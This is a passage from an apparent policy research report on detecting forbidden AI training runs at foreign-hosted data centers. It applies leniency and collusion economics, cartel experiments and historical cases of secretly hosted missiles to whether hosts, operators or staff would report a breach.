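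Researchers disagree about how much inspectors could rely on these methods. Harack and colleagues call it "very difficult" to classify workloads without declarations from the developer, even if nobody is hiding anything. They cite *Governing Through the Cloud* for this, although that paper was more optimistic about the largest runs. Before the 2026 experiments, Scher and Thiergart thought that classification by power use would probably be difficult against a determined state. The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may come to look more alike as developers put more computing power into inference and adapting finished models.

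The MIRI draft allows small training runs, so even a perfect classifier would not be enough. An operator would also have to know how large each run was, which it could estimate from billing records. Baker and colleagues consider classification too coarse to verify rules that ban only some kinds of training.

Classifying workloads might still be valuable because operators would find it harder to claim they didn't know about a breach. If an agreement required operators to monitor their chips for training, an honest operator would learn of most large runs on its machines. An operator that knew of a prohibited run and didn't report it would be colluding, and its records could prove the breach. Software measurements might be enough for an honest operator checking on its tenants, but inspectors who suspected the operator would need their own sensors.

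### Employees as sources

The operator as a company may decide to keep quiet, but its employees can still talk. Baker and colleagues list the kinds of staff who would know about three types of violation:

- For a false declaration, they name the AI researchers who worked on the model, the executives or officials who ordered the deception, and anyone who tampered with the monitoring.
- For an undeclared run at a known site, they add the staff who manage the computers.
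- For an undeclared site, they add construction workers, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and people in finance, procurement and legal departments.

The operator's employees would therefore know most about undeclared sites, which also need the most help from the host. They might know nothing about a false declaration about a model's training. The MIRI draft makes a similar point about undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues note that building and running a data center involves many people besides AI researchers, including the technicians who maintain the air conditioning.

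Nobody seems to have counted how many of an operator's employees would know about a breach. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers that introduced OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini. The GPT-4 paper names 287 people, 85 of them as core contributors. The Llama 3 paper names 529, including 222 core contributors, and the Gemini paper names 1,254, including 712. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out most data center staff. The GPT-4 paper, for example, thanks Microsoft's cloud division for its help without naming the employees.

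These numbers probably overstate how many people would know about a run just above the MIRI ceiling. They cover the whole development of a model, including work that a forbidden run might not need, and Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for several months. During an eight-hour run, only one or two shifts of data center staff would be at work, and they might have no reason to think the job was unusual. The developer's engineers would be more likely to know.

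Researchers also disagree about whether insiders would come forward. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work, partly because inspectors and regulators have used them in other fields. Scher and colleagues argue that countries would sign a strict agreement only if worry about AI were widespread, and that some employees would then share it. Harack and colleagues see "severe limitations in high-stakes environments", because a government could keep inspectors away from the people who had seen the violation or give the work only to loyal staff. Baker and colleagues say the outcome depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

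The pessimistic view seems more convincing for a short training run, where a developer could choose a small team, than for a large undeclared site, where hundreds of construction workers and suppliers would come and go. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people may know about a training run, but people will still have to build and maintain the data center.

Foreign hosting may also make it harder to keep everyone involved in a breach loyal. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, plans for the worst case, in which inspectors face "a colluding pact of a government and all its domestic companies". At Stargate UAE, the companies come from different countries. An Oracle employee in Abu Dhabi works for an American company but lives under the UAE's laws. She could speak to American authorities after leaving the country, but while she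 was still there, the UAE could punish her for talking to inspectors.

Baker and colleagues suggest ways to protect employees who report breaches. Employees would regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, and every visit would last the same amount of time so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. They would also see the parts of the employer's declarations about their own work. A technician who had never heard of a forbidden run might still know that a hall declared idle in March had been running at full power. The host would have to permit these visits, since the office would be on its territory. If it refused, the inspectors would at least know that it was keeping them from the staff.

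## Theory of when one party reports the others

Economists have long studied when one partner in a crime reports the others. Most of their models concern price-fixing cartels, bribery and organized crime, where the partners are firms or individuals. The basic reasoning also applies to a treaty breach at a foreign-hosted data center, though a host government differs from a firm or individual in several important ways.

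### The condition for silence

A party that knows about a breach stays silent if silence is worth at least as much to it as reporting:

gain + side payment − (chance of detection × loss if caught) ≥ value of reporting first

The gain is what the party gets from the breach, such as a better model or extra rent, before any side payment. The value of reporting first is leniency plus any reward, minus the harm from retaliation by the others. The condition treats a 10% chance of losing $800 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $80 million, and assumes the party expects everyone else to stay silent.

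This example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars. The last two columns show the side payment each party needs, or can afford to make, at two different probabilities of detection.

| Party | Gain | Loss if caught | Value of reporting first | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 | can pay 700 | can pay 400 |
| Operator | 100 | 800 | 300 | needs 280 | needs 360 |
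| Host | 200 | 500 | 250 | needs 100 | needs 150 |
| Host and operator merged | 300 | 1,300 | 300 | needs 130 | needs 260 |

At a 10% chance of detection, silence is worth 100 − 80 = 20 to the operator and reporting is worth 300, so the operator needs a payment of 280 to stay silent. The host needs 100. The developer can pay up to 700, which covers the combined 380, so neither reports. At a 20% chance, the operator and host together need 510 but the developer can pay only 400, so at least one of them reports.

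If the host government controls the operator, as at some Gulf sites, the two act as one party. Their gains and losses add up, but reporting is worth only 300 to them, because one party can report only once. At a 20% chance of detection, they need 260 to stay silent. The developer can afford that, so again no one reports.

The developer has to pay more to silence independent parties than a merged one, because it must pay each of them what that party could get by reporting, even though only the first to report could collect. It would have to pay the separate host and operator a total of 550, compared with 300 for the merged party.

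With these numbers, silence fails above a 17.4% chance of detection when the host and operator are separate, and above 23.3% when they are merged. Their independence therefore matters only when the chance of detection is between those two figures. If no one gained from reporting, silence would fail above 30.2% in both cases. So as long as the parties can bargain freely, an extra independent party makes silence harder to keep only if it would gain by reporting.

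Employees can further raise the cost of keeping a breach secret. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* describes a model by the economists Aubert, Kovacic and Rey in which employees can collect rewards for reporting their own firm. The firm then has to pay off every employee who knows. In the invented example, with a 10% chance of detection, the developer has 320 left after paying the host and the operator. If 40 employees knew about the breach and each could collect 10 by reporting it, keeping them all quiet would cost about 400. That is more than the developer has left, so silence would fail.

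Firms may respond to rewards for reporting by keeping the same staff for longer, so that fewer people learn the secret. Rewards could also encourage false reports, a problem at a data center where an employee might mistake permitted work for a forbidden run. Aubert, Kovacic and Rey find that a reward scheme could in principle attract only truthful reports, as long as the authority does not make mistakes too often.

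### Why reports come late

A developer facing a 20% chance of detection could work out in advance that it couldn't pay everyone, so it would probably not start the breach. The theory therefore predicts few reports at either level of risk, because breaches go ahead only when everyone involved expects to keep them secret. A report becomes likely when something changes after the breach has begun.

*Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) shows how an investigation can lead firms to confess after they have agreed to collude. In its model, a competition authority reviews some industries in each period. Suppose it reviews a tenth of all cartels and, if no firm confesses, convicts half of those. A cartel's risk of conviction is then 5% before a review and 50% once a review opens. Firms that accepted the smaller risk may now prefer to confess. If the authority offered leniency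 only before a review, no firm in the model would use it, because nothing would have changed since the firms decided to collude.

A data center's equivalent of a review might be a request for a month of rental records. In the invented example, silence would fail if the request raised the chance of detection from 10% to more than 17.4%, provided that the parties could still get leniency. Inspectors might not need much evidence. *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* (Sauvagnat, 2010) models an authority that alone knows how strong its case is, and finds that it may get confessions by opening an investigation even when the case is weak. Inspectors could presumably not do this too often, since the parties would learn that most requests led to no further action.

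Leniency can also encourage collusion, because a firm that expects a reduced fine risks less by joining a cartel. Motta and Polo conclude that an authority with enough resources to prevent collusion through full fines should not offer leniency, while one with limited resources usually should. Inspectors trying to find an eight-hour training run would almost certainly lack the resources to prevent breaches through full penalties alone.

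Motta and Polo would give the same discount to every firm that confesses, partly because they assume that the authority cannot convict a firm that has already broken with the cartel. Spagnolo points out that firms in such a model confess only when they have all agreed to, so no firm betrays another. The model is therefore better at explaining when confessions happen than why one partner would turn on the others.

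### The race to report first

Spagnolo's earlier *Divide et Impera* (2004) is about betrayal, and considers leniency for the first party to report. This protects a defector from the fine it would otherwise still risk, and from some of the punishment its partners could inflict. It also makes staying in the cartel riskier, because any partner might report first. Chen and Rey's *On the Design of Leniency Programs* (2012) also finds it useful to restrict leniency to the first informant.

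The fear of coming second can be enough to make a party report. Harrington (2013), in *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information*, models two firms whose cartel has already collapsed. Each has its own private evidence about how likely the authority is to convict them, and each must decide whether to apply for leniency without knowing what the other will do. If both apply, each has an equal chance of being first. A firm applies if it thinks the chance of conviction without any confession is higher than:

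θ − (1 − θ)/2 × q/(1 − q)

Here θ is the share of the fine that a firm with leniency still pays, and q is the chance that the other firm applies for leniency. If θ is 0.3, a firm that is sure the other won't apply will itself apply only if it thinks the chance of conviction is above 30%. If it thinks q is 20%, that threshold falls to about 21%. Once it puts q at about 46% or more, it applies even if it thinks the authority has no case.

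Harrington calls the fear of the authority the "prosecution effect" and the fear of the other firm the "pre-emption effect". The second magnifies the first. A firm that fears the authority more is more likely to apply for leniency, which gives its partner another reason to apply, and so on. In one of his examples, a firm granted leniency pays half the fine, and the authority has either a case certain to succeed or no case. When the chance of a strong case rises from 20% to 30%, the chance of conviction rises by 13.5 percentage points instead of the 10 points that increase alone would add.

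Each party to a breach would also know things the others didn't. The operator would know whether inspectors had asked for its rental records, and the developer would know whether an unhappy engineer had just resigned. Suppose the chance that inspectors detect the breach is 10%, and each party thinks there is a separate 10% chance that someone else will report it later. The total chance of exposure is then 19%, which is above the 17.4% threshold in the invented example, so a party might report today, while it could still be first. Inspectors could encourage this worry by not telling any of the parties what the others had handed over. Harrington gives similar advice to competition authorities that have raided several firms.

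His model has two important limits when applied to a treaty breach. It assumes that the firms have already stopped colluding and only want to minimize their penalties, but the parties to a breach may still be earning money from it and paying one another. The race also depends on some fear of the authority, so nobody in the model would apply if everyone knew that inspectors could never prove a breach.

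A single forbidden run may resemble insider trading more than a cartel that lasts for years. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, study one-time offenses by groups in which each offender's penalty discount depends on how early they report. If the discount is large, reporting is the best choice whatever the others do. If it is small, everyone might report or everyone might stay silent, depending on how much they trust each other. Landeo and Spier find that the second to report should sometimes get a discount too, particularly when the first one's evidence isn't enough to convict the rest. This could easily happen at a data center, because an operator's rental records alone usually wouldn't prove a breach. The developer's files or a second informer might have to supply the missing evidence.

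### Rewards and threats

Spagnolo proposes paying the first informer out of the fines on the others, which can make reporting profitable, whereas leniency can only cancel a punishment. If the reward is no larger than those fines, a group can't make money by breaking the rules and taking turns to report. He finds that a high enough reward could deter all cartels without any inspections, because no partner could trust another.

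In the invented example, with a 10% chance of detection, the developer could offer the operator up to 600 after paying the host. To outbid the developer, inspectors would have to raise the operator's value of reporting from 300 to more than 620. With no chance of detection, they would have to raise it to just over 1,050. If someone could collect it, a fine of 800 on the developer would cover that increase of 750.

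Governments rarely go this far, and moderate leniency can help partners in crime trust each other. Buccirossi and Spagnolo, in work that Spagnolo summarizes, consider an official who does an illegal favor in return for a later bribe. The official would normally worry about not getting paid, but if leniency reduces the penalty for confessing enough, he can credibly threaten to report the deal unless the bribe arrives. Each partner can therefore use what it knows about the other to enforce the deal. An operator that provided the machines before being paid could make the same threat. A reward for reporting removes this advantage, because the operator would have a reason to report even after the developer had paid, and the developer, foreseeing this, would trust the operator less.

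Spagnolo cites Ellis and Wilson's finding that firms may use leniency programs to damage a competitor. A cloud company that trains its own models would have a similar motive to report a tenant that was also its rival. But Ellis and Wilson also find that the threat of being reported can hold a cartel together once it has formed, because a member that cheats on the others can expect them to confess.

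### Operators who collude with the developers they supervise

An agreement that required operators to monitor their tenants would make the operators supervisors. Tirole developed the standard model of a corrupt supervisor in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; journal version 1986). An owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker, but the worker can pay the supervisor to hide what he learns. Tirole mainly argues that such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervision and communication within an organization. At a data center, the inspectors take the owner's place, the operator is the supervisor, and the developer, as tenant, is the worker.

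A developer may also pay an operator not to monitor it, which would leave the operator with nothing to report later. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes such a payment in advance, and finds that the owner can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring is cheap and likely to work. A deal to switch off software that recognizes training is more plausible than a deal not to count a tenant's machines, because the operator can hardly avoid knowing how many it has billed for.

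The side payments in the invented example are easy to calculate because each party knows the others' numbers. Real parties would have to guess. The developer might offer the operator 250, believing that was enough, when the operator needed 280 to stay silent. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (Laffont and Martimort, 1997) analyzes side deals between people with private information. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that a supervisor remains valuable whenever such gaps in knowledge hamper collusion, even if he can't prove what he reports. An operator's unproven suspicion about a tenant could therefore still be useful to inspectors.

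Inspectors would also have to choose between dealing with the operator directly and leaving it to the host. *Collusion and delegation under information control* (2020) explains how this choice affects side deals. When the authority deals with everyone directly, a party can refuse a corrupt offer and still take part in the official arrangement, but when it deals only with the supervisor, a party that refuses the supervisor's offer has no other way to take part. Economists have found that delegation does harm in some cases but not others, depending on how much there is to hide. None of the models includes a host that can arrest the operator's staff, and that power seems a stronger reason for a direct line to inspectors.

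### Punishing one side only

Another way to divide the parties is to punish only one of them. Basu (2011), in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe*, proposed making it legal to pay "harassment bribes" but not to take them. People pay these bribes to get something they are already entitled to, such as a tax refund that an official is holding back. When both sides have broken the law, both want to hide the evidence. If only the official has broken it, the person who paid can keep the evidence and report him as soon as the refund arrives. The official would expect this and not ask for the bribe.

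An AI agreement could similarly exempt operators from punishment and put the full penalty on developers. A developer would then be wary of asking an operator for help. But Basu limited his proposal to victims of extortion, and an operator that rents out machines for a forbidden run is usually a willing partner. An operator would also lose a customer by reporting, whereas the taxpayer loses nothing by reporting after the refund has arrived. The closest match to Basu's case is probably an operator whose host government threatens to cancel its permit unless it takes part. A blanket exemption would have the drawback Motta and Polo identify in leniency, because an operator could join a breach without risking punishment.

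### Whether the models fit governments

These models assume that an authority can punish everyone who took part, but nobody can fine a sovereign state as a court fines a firm. The models can still apply to states, because the condition for silence depends on losses of any kind. A host could lose its supply of advanced chips, foreign investment or an ally's protection. Another government would have to impose most of those losses, so the calculation should include the chance that it would.

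The developer might be unable to pay for silence even if nobody could punish the host. In the invented example at a 20% chance of detection, such a host would need a payment of 50 instead of 150. The host and operator together would then need 410, slightly more than the 400 the developer could pay. But leniency is worthless to a party that faces no punishment, and if it accounted for even 10 of the host's 250, the developer could pay for silence after all. To get such a host to report, an agreement would have to offer a reward, perhaps extra chips or help replacing the lost investment.

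A host government may also prefer to keep the secret and use it as leverage over the developer. Reporting is public, brings a single reward, and probably ends the relationship with the developer. A host that stays silent can ask for cheap access to the finished model, then for more investment, then for diplomatic support. In the example, at a 10% chance of detection, the developer could pay the host up to 420 and still keep the operator quiet, which would leave the host far better off than if it reported.

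But a host that uses its leverage is still asking for a side payment, and the same limits apply. At a 20% chance of detection, the developer can't pay both the host and the operator enough to stay silent, however skillfully the host bargains. If the host demands too much, there may be too little left for the operator, which could then report and make the secret worthless. A large reward for reporting also gives the developer less reason to pay, because the host might take the money and report anyway.

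These replies are weaker if the developer's home government also takes part in the breach. A host could then ask that government for weapons, chip licenses or political favors, and the developer's profit would no longer limit the payment. In the example, a contribution worth 110 from the home government would be enough to restore silence at 20%. A host might also tell a rival government about the breach privately, in exchange for something else, without telling the inspectors.

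A host that takes part in a breach can pay the operator to keep quiet, but it can also threaten to cancel permits, seize machines or prosecute employees. These threats make reporting less worthwhile for the operator. At a 20% chance of detection, the operator will stay silent if retaliation would mean a loss of 110. If the loss would be 400, inspectors would have to raise the reward by more than 290 to overcome the threat.

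Criminal organizations also punish informers, so some governments offer informers protection and money. *Accomplice-Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues) studies an Italian program that since 1991 has offered amnesty, protection and financial benefits to former mafia members who cooperate. It argues that fighting organized crime sometimes requires rewarding informants. An international body could similarly help an operator's staff leave the host country and compensate the company for lost assets. This would work best for an operator headquartered in another country, which could report from there. A company whose owners and business are all in the host country would be much harder to protect.

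Finally, an operator or a host may not believe a promise of leniency. The body that made the promise might change its mind, or a powerful member might punish the informer separately. Competition Policy International warns that high fines may discourage leniency applications altogether if firms don't trust the authority. Suppose the operator in the example would collect 300 if the promise held and lose 800 if it didn't. At a 20% chance of detection, the developer could still buy the operator's silence unless the operator was more than 90% confident in the promise.

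With a larger reward, the operator would need less confidence to report. If it could collect 600, it would need only about 71% confidence. Clear rules would also help, especially if they gave nobody discretion to withdraw leniency after a report. The reward could be held in an account that neither the host nor the developer's home government controlled. A host government would probably still be harder to convince than a company, because much of what it fears is diplomatic retaliation, and an inspecting body cannot promise that every government will forgive it.

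## Experiments and cartel statistics on reporting

Economists have tested parts of this theory by paying students to run imaginary firms. Three of the experiments share a basic design. They are reported in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs* (Hinloopen and Soetevent, 2008), *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) and *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust* (Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek, 2021). Students set prices in groups of two or three for at least 20 rounds and are paid in proportion to their profits. In any round they can agree to talk, and talking counts as forming a cartel. Depending on the version, an authority may catch the cartel and fine its members, and a member who reports it may escape the fine.

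The table shows how often groups had a cartel in each version.

| Experiment | Group size | What players could discuss | No authority | Fines only | Fines and leniency | Fines and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinloopen and Soetevent | 3 | Prices only | 47% | 27% | 13% | Not tested |
| Bigoni and colleagues | 2 | Prices only | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Dijkstra and colleagues | 2 | Anything | 86% | 39% | 25% | Not tested |

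The percentages are comparable only within a row, because the first row counts only rounds in which the group talked, while the other two keep counting a cartel until the authority learns of it. Fines made cartels rarer in all three experiments. Leniency clearly reduced them further in the first two, but in the third the drop from 39% to 25% could be due to chance.

### Why players report

The experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, with 390 students in Stockholm and Rome, gives the most detail on what makes a partner report. Each player earned 100 points per round when the two competed and 180 when both charged the price that maximized their joint profit. A player who secretly undercut that price could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20. The authority caught a tenth of unreported cartels each round and fined each member 200 points. Joining a cartel therefore raised a player's profit by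 80 points per round and carried an expected fine of 20, so the authority alone gave players little reason to stay out of one.

The partner was the greater danger. With leniency, 70% of the players who undercut also reported the cartel in the same round, before their partner could see their price. Almost none did so when reporters also had to pay the full fine. When reporters received their partner's fine as a reward, the share rose to 90%, and players reported 118 of 120 cartels in the round the cartels formed.

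These results support Spagnolo's case for rewards, but the reporting rates probably don't carry over to an operator. Players who reported were usually also taking their partner's customers. An operator has no price to undercut, and it loses a tenant if it reports. It would therefore have less reason than the students to report for leniency alone, and a reward would have to make up the difference. Even the students did not always protect themselves by reporting. In Hinloopen and Soetevent's experiment, only about half of the players who undercut the others and won the market reported the cartel, although reporting cost just one point.

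Rewards also seem to have led some students to form cartels only to betray their partner and collect the money. An operator could similarly encourage a developer to exceed the training limit and then claim a reward. Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten had suspected the same motive in an earlier experiment, reported in *Blowing the Whistle* (2007). Groups of three met only once in that experiment, and they formed more cartels with rewards than with fines alone. When Bigoni and colleagues let pairs meet repeatedly, cartels still formed but hardly any survived, and no pair took turns reporting to share the rewards.

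One remedy would be to exclude whoever started the breach from leniency, but this could backfire. *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust*, a research overview by Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent (2023), describes an experiment by Clemens and Rau in which excluding ringleaders led more players to become ringleaders. Partners presumably trust someone who can't gain by reporting. The developer would be the ringleader in most training breaches, so excluding it would assure the host and the operator that the developer had no reason to turn them in.

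Some players reported out of anger. In Bigoni and colleagues' experiment, 29% of players whose partner had cheated reported the cartel when there was no leniency, even though they had to pay the 200-point fine themselves. The figure was 32% in a version where players never met the same partner twice, so they could not have been reporting to deter that partner from cheating again. An engineer who felt betrayed might act like this, but a company's board or a foreign ministry would be more likely to weigh the consequences first.

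Another experiment by Bigoni and her co-authors, which Hinloopen and colleagues summarize, found that leniency can work even when the authority never catches anyone by itself. That is encouraging for inspectors who could easily miss an eight-hour training run. In Harrington's model, nobody applies for leniency if the authority can never prove a case, but the students in the experiment were still earning money together and had more to fear from each other. Hinloopen and colleagues also cite Chowdhury and Wandschneider's finding that leniency helps more when detection is rare and fines are high than when detection is common and fines are low.

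### When the parties can talk freely

Players in the first two experiments in the table could only exchange acceptable prices, whereas a host, an operator and a developer could discuss anything for as long as they liked. Dijkstra and colleagues instead gave 140 students in Groningen a chat window, which the students used to build trust. With leniency available, 73% of the groups that talked agreed not to report if an investigation opened. One pair agreed in its first chat that both would charge the maximum price, never talk again, and report only to punish cheating.

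Most players kept their price agreements. With leniency, they broke about 8% of them, whereas in the experiment by Hinloopen and Soetevent, someone undercut the agreed price in 97% of cartels. Leniency made players more cautious at first, and their first cartel formed in about the ninth round on average, compared with the fourth without leniency. After the authority broke up a cartel, the players often kept their prices high without communicating again.

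Part of the difference could come from group size, since these students played in pairs and those of Hinloopen and Soetevent in threes. But Andres and co-authors also found no significant drop in cartels when groups of three could chat, according to the overview by Hinloopen and colleagues. In an experiment by Apesteguia and colleagues, which also allowed free conversation, leniency lowered prices without clearly reducing the number of cartels. Clemens and Rau did find fewer cartels in groups of four that could chat, though the drop was only marginally significant. Later work has therefore confirmed the early success of leniency mainly for players who, unlike companies with a contract between them, can barely communicate.

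Dijkstra and colleagues also compared rare investigations that each had a 75% chance of finding the evidence with frequent ones that each had a 20% chance. Both gave a cartel a 15% risk of being caught per round. Players reported in about 26% of the rounds with a cartel when investigations were rare and thorough, but in only 5% when they were frequent and superficial. The samples were small, at 66 and 109 rounds. If the result holds up, inspectors would get more reports by examining a few data centers closely than by sending routine questions to all of them.

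### Whether a third party makes silence harder

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) describes experiments in which players chose how much to produce and could not talk to each other. Pairs sometimes colluded by holding back production. Groups of three usually produced about what theory predicts for competing firms, and groups of four or five never colluded.

Others have mostly confirmed this. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several later studies that found more collusion in smaller groups, including a replication by Roux and Thöni. In one of these studies, the difference between groups of two and three was not significant when the players were managers instead of students. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth gave players 1,200 rounds to learn to cooperate. Pairs gradually learned to collude, but no group of four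 colluded permanently.

The students had to guess each other's intentions, and talking removes much of that difficulty, so their results don't show that Stargate UAE, with three independent decision-makers, is close to the point where collusion fails. In a study that Dijkstra and colleagues cite, sellers who could only announce prices raised them in pairs but not in larger groups, while sellers who could chat reached monopoly prices. The experiments without communication are more relevant to tacit collusion, such as when an operator notices a strange training run and has to guess whether the host already knows and doesn't mind.

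Hinloopen and Soetevent found another reason why larger groups collude less. Individual students were about as willing to talk with leniency as without it, yet the share of rounds with a cartel halved. Everyone in the group had to agree before a cartel could form, and with leniency one member more often blocked the other two. This helps inspectors, because a breach becomes less likely as more parties have to agree to it. If each party would agree 80% of the time, independently of the others, two parties would both agree 64% of the time and three parties 51%.

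This veto would protect against a large undeclared site but not against a short forbidden run, which the developer can start alone.

### Side payments and bribes

The developer in a breach would probably pay the others for their silence, but few cartel experiments include such payments. Hinloopen and Onderstal ran one in which colluding bidders chose which of them would win an auction, and the winner then paid the rest. Hinloopen and colleagues report that leniency was ineffective there. Dijkstra and colleagues say the same experiment found more cartels with leniency, but the overview, which Hinloopen and Onderstal both helped write, shows no significant change in how many formed. Neither account suggests that leniency can break up a group whose members pay each other.

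Bribery is a closer match in another respect, because the two sides have different roles. In an experiment by Schikora, letting both sides blow the whistle could make corruption more stable, since each could threaten to expose a partner who cheated. The effect disappeared when only the official got leniency and could keep most of the money from an unfinished deal. The official could then take the bribe, do nothing for it and safely report the briber.

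If the operator is in the official's position, an agreement could let it keep the rent from a forbidden run that it reported. A developer would then have to worry that the operator would take the rent and report the run. This reverses Basu's proposal, which protects the person who pays.

No player in these laboratory games could arrest another. Average earnings were roughly €14 to €26, and the worst outcome was going home with less. Professionals often behave like students in such games, though not always, according to Hinloopen and colleagues. Nationality may matter as well. Bigoni and colleagues measured the share of players who tried to form a cartel when they first met a partner. In Rome, it was 71% with fines alone and 22% with leniency. In Stockholm, it fell only from 66% to 53%, which could be chance. If two European cities can differ this much, no one knows how large any effect would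 be on an Emirati official and an American cloud company.

### What happened to real cartels

Statistics on real cartels cover companies that faced large fines, but they leave out undetected cartels. The economist Nathan Miller tried to account for these in the United States, which strengthened its leniency program in 1993. He inferred the hidden cartels from changes in the number that the authorities detected, a method that Bigoni and colleagues describe briefly.

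Suppose 10 new cartels form each year, the authority catches a tenth of all existing cartels each year, and cartels end only when caught. In the long run there will be 100 cartels, and the authority will catch 10 a year. If leniency doubles the detection rate, the authority catches 20 in the first year. The number of cartels then shrinks, and the yearly catch falls back to 10, because the authority can't keep catching more cartels than form. If the catch settles at 6 instead, only 6 new cartels are forming each year. An early jump in the catch therefore suggests better detection, and a later fall below the old level suggests deterrence. Miller found evidence of both in the United States.

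The European results are weaker. Brenner studied 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. According to Hinloopen and colleagues, he found that investigations became about a year and a half shorter after the EU introduced leniency in 1996, but he found no increase in the number of cartels detected and little evidence that leniency deterred them. In 2002 the EU clarified the conditions for full immunity, and another study found that more firms then reported themselves. That fits the argument that informers need to trust the promise of leniency. But the new rules applied across the EU at once, so there was no unaffected group of countries for comparison.

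The laboratory and field results therefore differ for Europe's first program but are roughly consistent for the American one. Both also suggest that much collusion survives. Dijkstra and colleagues cite estimates that authorities have a 13% to 17% chance of catching a cartel in a given year in the United States and about a 13% chance in the EU. At 15% a year, roughly half of all cartels would still be secret after four years and a fifth after ten. The true detection rate is probably lower, because researchers can only study cartels that somebody eventually exposed.

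About half of American leniency applications and 70% of Dutch ones came after an investigation had begun, according to the same paper. Motta and Polo's model predicts such late confessions, and they mean that leniency can't fully replace inspections.

The closest evidence on whether differing interests make reporting more likely comes from 132 cartels that the European Commission penalized between 1996 and 2020. According to Hinloopen and colleagues, Jiménez and two co-authors found that cartels were more likely to report themselves when their members were more diverse and when they expected higher fines. A host government, an operator and a developer differ more from one another than the companies in any of those cartels did. But a single authority could fine all of those companies, and it couldn't fine a host government.

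Another European study, by Heim and co-authors (a different Heim from the one who wrote about cloud companies), found that after countries adopted effective leniency programs, domestic companies there began buying more minority stakes in other companies, possibly to hold their cartels together. Hinloopen and colleagues treat this as suggestive, and companies buy shares for many other reasons. Still, the finding gives some support to the concern that, for sites in the Gulf, stakes like MGX's in OpenAI could discourage reporting.

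Leniency applications in Europe have fallen considerably in recent years, according to a 2022 OECD report that the overview cites. By Miller's reasoning, fewer cartels may be forming. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, doubted in 2021 that cartels were close to disappearing. Marvão and Spagnolo blame "leniency inflation", in which so many cartel members get a discount that nobody needs to hurry to report. An agreement that rewarded the host, the operator and the developer alike for reporting could have the same problem.

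### Immunity from only one authority

Another suggested cause of the decline is a 2014 EU directive that made it easier for a cartel's victims to claim compensation. A firm that confesses may escape the fine but then be sued by its customers. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues recount that Lufthansa reported the air cargo cartel and received full immunity from fines, but the German railway company Deutsche Bahn then sued it for €1.76 billion. They ask whether Lufthansa would have come forward if it had expected the lawsuit.

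In a laboratory experiment, the threat of private lawsuits made students less likely to form cartels, but the cartels that did form were more stable, presumably because reporting had become expensive. Hinloopen and colleagues also report that the extra stability disappeared when the rules protected the whistleblower from paying damages.

A foreign operator that reported a breach could face similar risks. If Oracle reported a forbidden run at Stargate UAE, an inspecting body could spare it the agreement's penalties, but OpenAI might still sue it for breach of confidentiality, the UAE might prosecute its local staff, and the US government might punish it under export rules. The lawsuit against Lufthansa came from a customer rather than a second government, but a company deciding whether to report would consider both kinds of loss. One rule change was enough to protect the whistleblower in the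 experiment, but Oracle would need an inspecting body and at least two governments to promise it protection, and one of those governments might have taken part in the breach.

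## Secret weapons, prisons and bank accounts hosted abroad

No government took part in the cartels or the laboratory games, so they can't show how a host government would behave. Some evidence comes from countries that have secretly hosted other governments' missiles, nuclear weapons and prisons, or helped foreigners hide money from the tax authorities in their home countries. Historians, courts and journalists have documented four such cases well enough to say roughly who had to cooperate, who knew, how long they kept quiet and who finally talked.

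### Soviet missiles in Eastern Europe

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. They signed it on December 8, 1987. It took effect on June 1, 1988, and ended on August 2, 2019, after the United States withdrew, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*. Each side declared its missiles and let the other's inspectors watch it destroy them. By the end of May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

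The Soviet total included 239 SS-23s, mobile missiles with a range of about 500 kilometers that could carry nuclear or conventional warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997), the Soviet Union had also given 24 each to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Those 72 missiles, nearly a quarter of the known SS-23s, were not included in the total.

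Keeping the missiles secret required the cooperation of four governments. Moscow had to avoid mentioning them during the negotiations, and each of its three allies had to keep them in its army without telling anyone. In East Germany they belonged to a missile brigade at Demen, so its soldiers must have known, and presumably their commanders and the defense ministry did too. Western intelligence services closely watched the Soviet army remove its own missiles from East Germany in 1988, but they missed the East German ones. *Abzug unter Beobachtung* (Gunold, 2021) concludes that this was apparently because they paid too little attention to the East German army.

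The secret came out in early 1990, a few months after mass protests drove East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, from office. On February 23 the US government told Congress that the Soviet Union had eliminated all 957 of its shorter-range missiles. Within days an article in the East German press revealed East Germany's SS-23s, according to an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1990). US satellites then found a launcher and a transporter. On March 7, less than two weeks before the country's first free election, the reformist communist government of Hans Modrow admitted that it had 24 of the missiles. It said it had begun destroying the system in February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E. Germany Admits It Has Missiles Banned by Treaty* (1990).

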